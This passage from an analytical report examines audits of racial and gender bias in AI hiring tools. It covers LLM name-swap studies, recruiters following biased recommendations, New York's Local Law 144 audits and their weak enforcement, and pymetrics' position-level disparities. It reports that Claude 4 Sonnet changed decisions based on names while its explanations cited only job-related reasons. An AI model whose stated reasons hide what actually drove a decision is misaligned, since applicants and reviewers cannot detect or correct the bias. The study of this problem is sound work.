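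The model version may also differ, since OpenAI released more than one under the name GPT-3.5, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* lists its version as a release from May 2023. The profiles in that audit were short records of schools, employers and job titles, so the name made up more of what the model read. In Wilson and Caliskan's retrieval test, cutting the résumés to a name and a job title increased biased outcomes by 22.2%, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. But that test used embedding models, which may react to short texts differently from GPT-3.5.

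The audits also tested names on different kinds of applicant. GPT-3.5 approved 91% of the entry-level profiles, so a name could change the decision only for the weakest ones. The Texas audit compared scores averaged over applicants of every quality. Both results could be right if the model favoured White-coded names among the weakest applicants and minority names among the rest. GPT-3.5 has since been withdrawn, so it may no longer be possible to check this.

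### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept the résumés the same and changed the text around them. They put different names and pronouns on 111 real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, one of which also forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

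With a plain prompt, four open models had racial gaps of about 2 points or less. A more detailed prompt included a real company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta as the company, Mistral Small's gap rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Those gaps disappeared when the models gave brief reasons first, but returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

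The gaps stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted one possible cause, the phrases in Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds. The gaps also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

The models' written explanations did not show that names had affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams, saying her skills from military IT work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly citing his lack of experience at modern technology companies. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

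Part of the increase may come from stricter decisions. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates in the plain setting and 40% in the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. The table shows this for normally distributed scores, assuming a name lowers every score by a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Favoured version accepted | Other version accepted | Gap (points) | Ratio of the rates |
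|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.9% | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 77.1% | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 17.3% | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.0 | 0.81 |

By the same reasoning, a drop in acceptance from 87% to 40% would widen a 2-point gap to about 3.6 points. Mistral Small's gap widened to 11 points, so the added text seems to have done more than make the model stricter.

Strictness does not explain the difference between two results on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the model accepted 40% of applicants and favoured Black-coded names by only 0.37 points. In Karvonen and Marks's test with Meta's culture text, a preview version favoured Black candidates by at least 6 points. Both prompts named the employer, but only Karvonen and Marks included the culture text and instructions against discrimination, and they used real résumés. Any of these differences could explain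 why their gap was at least 16 times as large.

Removing names would not have eliminated the bias. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, adding an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one of similar standing. The open models favoured alumni of the Black colleges.

The researchers had more success changing the open models' internal calculations. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over synthetic scenarios about Black people and about White people, and used the difference between the averages as the direction that represents race. They found a direction for sex the same way. Then, as the model processed the real résumés, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along both directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The correction came from synthetic scenarios, but it worked on real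 résumés even with company details in the prompt, where the instructions against discrimination had failed. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have.

The study covered only IT jobs, and most prompts had no detailed job description, so even its realistic setting did not closely match real screening. Newer models may also respond differently. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tried to provoke bias in three more recent models with weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about culture fit. The effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout, though the open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. A preference for candidates who seemed more experienced came mostly from how the researchers had built the résumés, but a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual.

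*Minimal But Conditional* also included a positive control, a test in which the right answer is known. The models responded to real differences in candidates' quality, so the small effects can't be explained by models ignoring the résumés. But this doesn't show how small a racial gap the audit could have detected. Planting a gap of known size, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, tests this more directly.

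### Choosing between two applicants

A model that compares applicants may react to names more strongly than one that scores them separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two similar CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose the better candidate. He then repeated the test with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and 30,690 decisions, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time.

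Exchanging the names puts each sex once on each CV and once in each position, so the quality of the CVs and their order cancel out of the 56.9%. The two averages also show what would have happened with a fixed order:

| Order in the prompt | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman first | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man first | 43.4% | 56.6% |

An auditor who always listed the man first would have concluded that the models preferred men.

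Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". The models slightly preferred A, but when each label was given to the man and the woman equally often, they chose men and women at equal rates. The preference for women therefore came from the names. It grew when the CVs also stated the candidate's sex, with the models choosing the woman 58.9% of the time, and was stronger in professions with a higher share of women.

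When the same models scored the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model had a significant gap. The CVs in each pair were so alike that many pairs would presumably have tied on score, but a forced choice turns even a slight preference into a decision. The paired result would therefore overstate the effect in a tool that scores applicants separately, and the separate scores would understate it in a tool that picks between similar finalists.

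All 22 models were found to favour women significantly, but the significance test counts each decision twice, once as choosing the woman and once as not choosing the man. This inflates the test statistic by about 40%. The overall preference is far too large for that to matter, but a model's slight preference might not be significant once the error is corrected.

Comparisons are hard to interpret without this kind of balancing. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) had five models score résumés separately and also rank them in small batches with one résumé per group. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for five racial groups were within 0.05 points of each other, but in batches of five its average rank was 1.7 for Black applicants and 4.3 for Native American applicants, where 1 is best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the man first in about 89% of pairs of one man and one woman, although it was among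 the models that favoured women in Rozado's test. The résumés in each batch came from different people, so these rankings may reflect the résumés, or their order, as much as the names.

### Salary estimates

Even for the same résumés, the favoured group can depend on what the model is asked to produce. Keita and colleagues found that average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role (regular recruiter or senior expert). The models also suggested management jobs to male versions slightly more often and described female versions in warmer terms.

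Much of this came from the wording added along with the names, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The follow-up test combined each kind of name with each kind of wording on 300 résumés. The table shows how much the male name, title and pronouns raised the regular recruiter's estimate, and how much the male wording raised it.

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Both together |
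|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the wording explains the whole male advantage. When the models acted as the senior expert, only Llama still had a significant 2.0% name effect, while the wording mattered for all four. The warmer descriptions of women also mostly repeated words already in the résumés.

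Keita and colleagues point out that their result need not conflict with the preference for women that Karvonen and Marks found, because estimating a salary differs from choosing whom to interview. A model may predict higher pay for men because men earn more in the labour market, and could still select women for interview more often. An audit of salary estimates is useful to an employer who uses a model to set offers, but is poor evidence about selection rates.

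### From a score to an interview

A name-swap audit usually tests one step of a longer process. Suppose a model advances 40% of résumés with White-coded names and 37% of the same résumés with Black-coded names. An earlier filter for a required licence lets through half of all applicants, and recruiters later interview half of those the model advances. If neither step depends on names, 10% of applicants would get an interview with White-coded names and 9.25% with Black-coded names. The neutral steps shrink the gap from 3 percentage points to 0.75, but they don't reduce the relative disadvantage, because the ratio between the rates is still 0.925.

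An earlier filter can also change the gap at the scoring step. If it removes the weakest applicants, a larger share of those who remain may be close to the model's cutoff, where names matter most. The gap in practice could then be larger than in a test on all applicants.

Recruiters who review a tool's recommendations may also change the disparity. Many employers rely on people to catch the tool's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. An audit of the tool alone overstates the final disparity if reviewers correct a biased recommendation, but the disparity passes into the decision if they follow it.

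Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could control which group was favoured and how often. They based the moderate levels of bias on a simulation with the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested.

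The table shows how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates, as estimated from 1,526 scenarios.

| Recommendations | Favoured White candidates | Mostly White choices, high-paid jobs | Mostly White choices, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | Equally | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | About 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
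| Moderately biased against them | About 25% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | Always | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | Never | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted completely one-sided advice only a little. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and the advice influenced even some participants who thought it was poor or unimportant. When participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, some choices shifted by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

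The experiment probably makes reviewers look more compliant than they would be with applicants of varying quality. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a weaker one, and a recruiter may resist more when the tool recommends someone clearly worse. Without advice, participants showed no significant racial preference, unlike the employers in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, so the laboratory task may not reflect how recruiters behave at work. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that a human reviewer will remove a gap found in the tool.

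### What a test has to copy

The most reliable way to copy a deployment is to use its own requests. If the vendor stores what its software sends to the model, an auditor can take a sample, change only the names and submit both versions through the same software. This keeps the instructions, company text, settings and order of applicants the same. It also tests the model on the employer's real applicants, with the usual share of borderline cases.

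An auditor without stored requests has to rebuild them. That requires the exact model version, the full prompt, including anything the employer has added, real job advertisements, and résumés in the format the tool receives. If the tool compares applicants, the test needs batches of the same size, with each name appearing equally often in each position. The auditor also has to use the employer's cutoff or the real number of interview places.

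An auditor can do a simple check on the rebuilt test by comparing its selection rate with the live tool's. If the live tool advances 30% of applicants and the rebuilt test advances 85% of similar ones, the auditor has missed something that could easily change the name-swap gap too. A matching rate doesn't prove the rebuilt test is right, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted 40% of applicants in the audit that found almost no gap.

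A vendor may sell the same software to hundreds of employers, each with its own company description and cutoff. One test can't represent them all, so the auditor should test a sample of real configurations and report the largest gaps as well as the average. In Karvonen and Marks's study, gaps averaged over the four anti-discrimination instructions reached 12 points, but the gap for a single combination of model, context and instruction reached 15.

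When a recruiter makes the decision, the auditor can show the tool's real output to recruiters with their usual workload and time limits. Half of them would see each application with one name and half with the other, so that nobody sees both versions. This takes far more effort than testing the model alone, but an employer who relies on recruiters to correct the tool has no other direct way to check that they do.

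A test's copy of the screening system stops being accurate when the vendor changes the model or the employer rewrites the prompt. An auditor who has kept the test requests can update them and run them again, which takes much less work than building the test.

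## The bias audits published in New York

An outcome audit uses decisions that the live tool has already made about real applicants, so it shouldn't need to rebuild the employer's screening system. New York City's Local Law 144 has required covered employers to publish such audits since July 2023. But some of the published ratios are based mostly on other employers' applicants, and a few aren't based on real applicants.

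Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They knew of no public list kept by the city, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors, which contain 116 audits if each tool and each job is counted separately. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

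Many of the tools do not screen résumés. Eightfold's matching model and ADP's candidate relevancy tool come fairly close to doing so, but HireVue sells video interviews and assessments, and one of HackerRank's tools detects plagiarism. The collection is therefore better evidence about how outcome audits work in practice than about language models.

### Whose applicants the audits describe

Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning results from real use of the tool. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

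An auditor may pool historical data from several employers and jobs. Suppose the invented employer's 460 applicants are part of a pool of 10,000 White and 1,500 Black applicants, and the tool advances 40% of the White applicants and 38% of the Black applicants. The pooled ratio is 0.95. If the tool had rejected all 60 of the invented employer's Black applicants instead of advancing 18, the pooled ratio would still be 0.92. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

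Pooling may also explain why different employers posted identical results, which the researchers call "silent duplicates". For example, some of the results by sex in the drug company Pfizer's 2023 audit match the clothing retailer Burlington's results for graduate and intern jobs. Reports from the airline JetBlue and the bank Citizens also seem to share results with them. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with duplicates, and all but one of those audits described HireVue's tools. The researchers could not establish the cause of every duplicate. Still, a reader of Burlington's report would reasonably assume that the figures were about Burlington.

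Burlington's report on allocation analysts also gives the same results for women of two or more races at two different cutoffs. Both results could be correct, because a very small group might have no members who scored between the cutoffs, and the selection rate would then be the same at both.

The rule counts any data that isn't historical as test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Every group then has the same chance of scoring above the median, so the ratios for large groups come out close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In the test data for HackerRank's image analysis system, every group had the same selection rate.

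### Ratios below 0.8 and above 1

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues also treated the results by sex, by race, and by the two combined as separate sets, and 23% of these sets had a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios were in the results for sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% had fewer clear trends in which groups did best and worst.

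Chance alone often produces low ratios among 14 small groups, so these results don't show that half the tools discriminate. Comparing all men with all women is much less noisy, which may be why there were no low ratios for sex alone. Chance could also explain the lack of a pattern in the 59%, but so could real disparities that differ from tool to tool. The researchers published their dataset, so anyone could run the shuffling test described earlier on the audits that give group sizes.

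In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the law's formula divides by the highest rate. One audit seems to have used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data, then reported a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate. The other cases were apparently all DCI's audits of HireVue tools, which combined the data in a way that did not always make the group with the highest rate the comparison group.

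Using a lower rate as the denominator raises the other groups' ratios. If all the ratios in a table have the same denominator and the largest is 1.25, a reader can calculate the ratios as the law defines them by dividing each one by 1.25. A posted 0.90 then becomes 0.72. Excluding very small groups from the denominator is still statistically sensible.

The 54% amounts to about 63 audits. DCI conducted nearly all of them for a few employers, although it wrote only a fifth of the 44 reports. Percentages of audits therefore don't reliably indicate percentages of employers.

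Some tables also listed selection rates that did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The researchers left HackerRank's two tools out of their analysis of the ratios because applicants would not want to be selected by them, so a high selection rate is bad for the group.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Several audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones. The ratios leave these people out, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could change the results. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, the tool advanced *s* of them, and another *x* applicants belong to no recorded group. Then:

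s / (a + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower bound is the group's selection rate if all *x* applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper bound is the rate if they all belong to the group and all advanced. Dividing both bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds for the impact ratio.

Suppose another 100 people applied to the invented employer without stating their race. The table keeps the White selection rate at 40%.

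| Assumption about the 100 applicants | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black and none advanced | 18/160 = 11.3% | 0.28 |
| All are Black and all advanced | 118/160 = 73.8% | 1.84 |
| 13 are Black and none of them advanced | 18/73 = 24.7% | 0.62 |
| 13 are Black and 4 of them advanced | 22/73 = 30.1% | 0.75 |
| 13 are Black and all 13 advanced | 31/73 = 42.5% | 1.06 |

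The first two rows are the bounds from the formula. At the upper bound, Black applicants have the highest selection rate, and the law's formula would give White applicants a ratio of 0.54. The missing answers could therefore hide adverse impact on either group.

Among the published ratios for which the researchers could calculate bounds, 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. Each lower bound rests on the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group and that the tool rejected all of them. The calculation repeats this assumption for each group, although the same people can't all be Black in one row and Asian in the next. Any one of those ratios could therefore be below 0.8, but they could not all be at their lower bounds together. In very small groups, even a few unknown applicants can let the ratio take almost any value.

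The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the invented pool, 13% of the known applicants are Black, so about 13 of the 100 unknown applicants would be counted as Black. The ratio then stays at 0.75 if four of the 13 advanced, but rises to 0.82 if six did. Proportional shares are likely to be much closer to the truth than putting everyone in one group, although Gerchick and colleagues reasonably doubt that people who leave the questions blank resemble those who answer.

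The researchers also recommend publishing the selection rate of the unknown applicants, which the law doesn't require. An auditor could use it to narrow the bounds, but only slightly in the invented pool. If the tool advanced 39 of the 100 unknown applicants, the ratio is lowest when all 61 rejected people are Black and all 39 advanced people are White, and highest when the reverse is true. The bounds are 0.33 and 1.66 if the White rate is allowed to change as well. Getting more applicants to answer would narrow the bounds much more. With 20 unknown applicants instead of 100, even the extreme assumption gives bounds of 0.56 and 1.19.

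### Who publishes an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant might. In autumn 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website, LinkedIn profile and Indeed profile. The researchers confirmed that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that applicants are supposed to receive. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

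Even these shares may be too high. The researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they had already identified in a pilot search for audits. Most of the others had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample also provides little information about jobs that don't require a degree.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, since coverage depends partly on how much weight an employer gives the tool's output. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one. Of 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

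Even among the 18 employers with audits, some had posted the same report as their vendor, leaving only 13 different reports.

### Selective publication

An employer has more reason to post a good result than a bad one. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

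Withholding an audit could cost an employer less than publishing it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A low ratio on the employer's website would be useful evidence for a claimant. Since 2025, the risk of such a lawsuit has come mainly from private claimants.

Of the 386 ratios, 9 (2.3%) were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Much of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

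The 53% shows that employers post some unfavourable results, but selective posting could still distort the overall picture. Suppose half of all completed audits contain a low ratio, and employers post 30% of those and 90% of the rest. Three quarters of the posted audits would then have no low ratio. The real percentages are unknown because nobody counts the audits that employers don't post.

Gerchick and colleagues also cite a concern that auditors could try several datasets before finishing an audit and report the most favourable result. They found 2024 successor reports for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, while others used newer data or a mixture of old and new. Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, so a reader could no longer see what had changed.

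### How the city enforces the law

The city's consumer and worker protection department has done little to find withheld audits. In June 2025, its then-commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She promised to continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

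In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received only two complaints about such tools, according to the news site Hoodline (2026). Applicants may have had trouble reaching the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never got there. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the firm behind the duplicate results, so they have an interest in how the city checks audits.

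The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had already published something, and the reviews could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

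The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, monitor the annual audit requirement and seek technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to study why so few people complain. The department therefore has no way to find most withheld audits, since applicants are unlikely to complain about audits they don't know exist.

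The city has since taken more interest in the subject. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, and a bill from May 2026 would create an office with an online complaint portal. Sam Levine, the department's new commissioner, has a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is not yet clear whether any of this has led to closer checks on hiring audits.

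Gerchick and colleagues propose the more direct solution of making employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. This would make selective publication much harder, although an employer could still decide that the law does not cover its tool.

### What one posted ratio says about an employer

A reader can usually learn very little from a posted ratio of 0.92 about how the employer's own applicants fared. In the pooled example above, an employer whose tool rejected every Black applicant could have posted that figure. To rule this out, a reader needs to know whose applicants are in the data, which job they applied for and how many people of unknown race the auditor left out. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and in 86% they could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.

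A low ratio deserves more attention, because employers have a reason to withhold it. If a report shows a ratio of 0.6 for a group of several hundred applicants and few people of unknown race, the tool probably did select that group less often in the data used. The reader still has to check that the data came from this employer before drawing a conclusion about its hiring.

An auditor's verdict can be less informative than the impact ratios. BABL AI stated that Eightfold's matching model had "passed" its standards, in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool in any respect. Every tool it examined may have met its standards, or employers and vendors may have kept failed audits private.

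A report is most useful to readers when it uses the employer's own applicants for one job and the cutoff the employer actually applies, gives the number of people in each group, and accounts for nearly everyone who applied. Local Law 144 permits such reports but also much weaker ones.

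## Disparities measured in tools that employers used

The audits posted in New York rarely report results for a single job at a single employer. The vendor pymetrics gave outside researchers data at that level. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana, Creel and colleagues analyse 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

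The tool scored how applicants played online games. It was not a language model and did not read résumés, so the study is direct evidence about disparities in screening software that employers used, but only indirect evidence about language models.

### How pymetrics screened applicants

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, altruism and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics took the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role and trained a model to tell it apart from the gameplay of random people in its database. Applicants who played like the current employees scored high. The tool recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on average 58% of applicants did.

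Positions received about 2,400 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection. This is probably right for most employers, but some clients saw results as three colours or five tiers and may have used other cutoffs.

A name-swap audit would have found no discordant pairs at any of the positions, because the models received only gameplay data and always gave the same data the same score.

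The vendor, pymetrics, had also tried to remove disparities before deployment. It funded a study in which outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact.

### The results position by position

Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers also pooled the positions and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

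Under the Uniform Guidelines, adverse impact is assessed for each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact against a group only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant in a two-proportion test. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The last two columns of the table use results corrected for multiple tests.

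| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

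The 10.6% represents 82 of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants, not a share of all 1,746 positions. Those 82 positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

The 82 positions averaged nearly 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other tested positions averaged fewer than 170. Significance tests detect a low ratio more easily when there are many applicants. This partly explains why the 25.9% is high, and it means the 10.6% probably excludes some disparities at positions with few applicants.

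Where the researchers found adverse impact, the gaps were large. If the tool had recommended Black applicants at the leading group's rate in the 82 positions, it would have made 11,513 more recommendations. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points across the 40,000 applications. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 recommendations, or about 25 points.

Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and Black men sent 35% of theirs to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Both shares are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants, perhaps partly because the highest rate among many small groups is more likely to be inflated by chance.

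The disparities also varied by occupation. After the correction, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 sales positions.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Even if the tool had treated every group equally, a test at the 5% level would have shown Black applicants significantly behind a fixed comparison group at about 19 of 772 positions by chance, though some of those positions would have had impact ratios above 0.8.

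Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. With 772 tests, the threshold is 0.05/772 for the smallest p-value and 82 × 0.05/772, or 0.0053, for the 82nd smallest. A p-value of 0.0053 corresponds to a *z* of about 2.8, compared with the usual cutoff of 1.96. If the individual tests are valid, no more than about four of the 82 findings should be false on average.

The individual tests have a flaw that the correction does not fix. They compare each group with the group that had the highest selection rate at that position, and that rate is often high partly by luck. But the results for Hispanic applicants suggest that this was not a large problem. Hispanic applicants submitted nearly as many applications as Black applicants, about 133,000 against 155,000, and the researchers tested both groups in the same way. If luck in the comparison group had produced most of the 82 findings,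 there should have been many more than six for Hispanic applicants.

The uncorrected count of 136 can also matter, because a rejected applicant who sues over one position has run only one test, and the usual 5% threshold applies. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about the EEOC, which may choose to investigate a single employer. But if a lawyer searches hundreds of positions and sues over the worst one, the correction is needed.

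### How pooling hides a gap

An invented employer uses one tool for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 120 of 300 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse worker | 70 of 100 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 234 of 400 (58.5%) | 1.00 |

The tool recommends Black applicants for the analyst job much less often than White applicants, and the difference is statistically significant (*z* = 2.9). In the pooled data, Black applicants have the higher selection rate because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends 70% of all applicants.

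Pooling would hide the gap even if both groups had applied to the two jobs in equal numbers. The pooled rates would then be 55% and 47%, a ratio of 0.85, because the warehouse job dilutes the gap in the analyst job. The Mantel–Haenszel test corrects for the different mix of jobs but still produces one average, so an auditor has to look at each job separately to find that gap.

In the pymetrics data, the 11,513 missing recommendations equal 7.4% of all applications from Black applicants. Adding them would raise the overall Black selection rate from 52.5% to about 60%, above the White rate of 58.3%. The gaps at the 82 positions were therefore large enough to account for the entire pooled difference. The pooled ratio of 0.90 looks like a mild disparity across all positions and obscures the severe disparities at some of them.

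Grouping positions by occupation hid almost as much of the disparity. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which the overall impact ratio for Black or Asian applicants was below 0.8.

### Missing race data and other limits

Nearly 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Some chose not to answer, but employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask, so the data are probably missing for whole positions as well as for individuals. Bommasani and colleagues did not infer anyone's race, and they had no names to infer it from.

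They expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, because they could not test many positions or count many affected applicants. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since employers that let a vendor collect race data may differ from those that refuse.

The applicants' locations make the results harder to relate to US law. Among applicants whose country was known, about a third were in the United States, and London was the most common city. Title VII may therefore not cover some of the 82 positions. The Asian category may also combine Asian Americans with applicants living in India, so a difference between countries could look like a difference between races.

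The study establishes adverse impact but not disparate impact, because the researchers could not determine whether the tool was job-related or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful one with smaller gaps. They had no measure of the applicants' abilities or of how well the scores predicted job performance.

It also shows the limits of removing disparities during training. A vendor can equalise selection rates only among the people in its own data, and the applicants to a particular job may play the games differently. The constraint may still have helped, since more than 82 positions might have shown adverse impact without it, but an employer could not have relied on it to prevent adverse impact.

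### Repeated rejections by one vendor

An applicant who applies to several employers that use the same vendor may not get independent chances. pymetrics reused an applicant's gameplay for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average for the whole dataset, that figure would have been about 3%. The observed rate also exceeded the researchers' more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate.

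Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with Kline and colleagues' field experiment, in which repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, while the pymetrics applicants were real people whose appeal varied. Weaker applicants would be rejected more often even if every employer used a different vendor.

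In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with its other models. Among the 939 applicants and 495 models with usable results, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Applicants who received no recommendations in reality would therefore have received some from other models, though many of the 495 jobs would not have interested them.

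An impact ratio for one employer cannot measure this accumulation. A Black applicant who applies to several of the 82 positions faces the disadvantage each time, but each employer's audit counts only that employer's rejection.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

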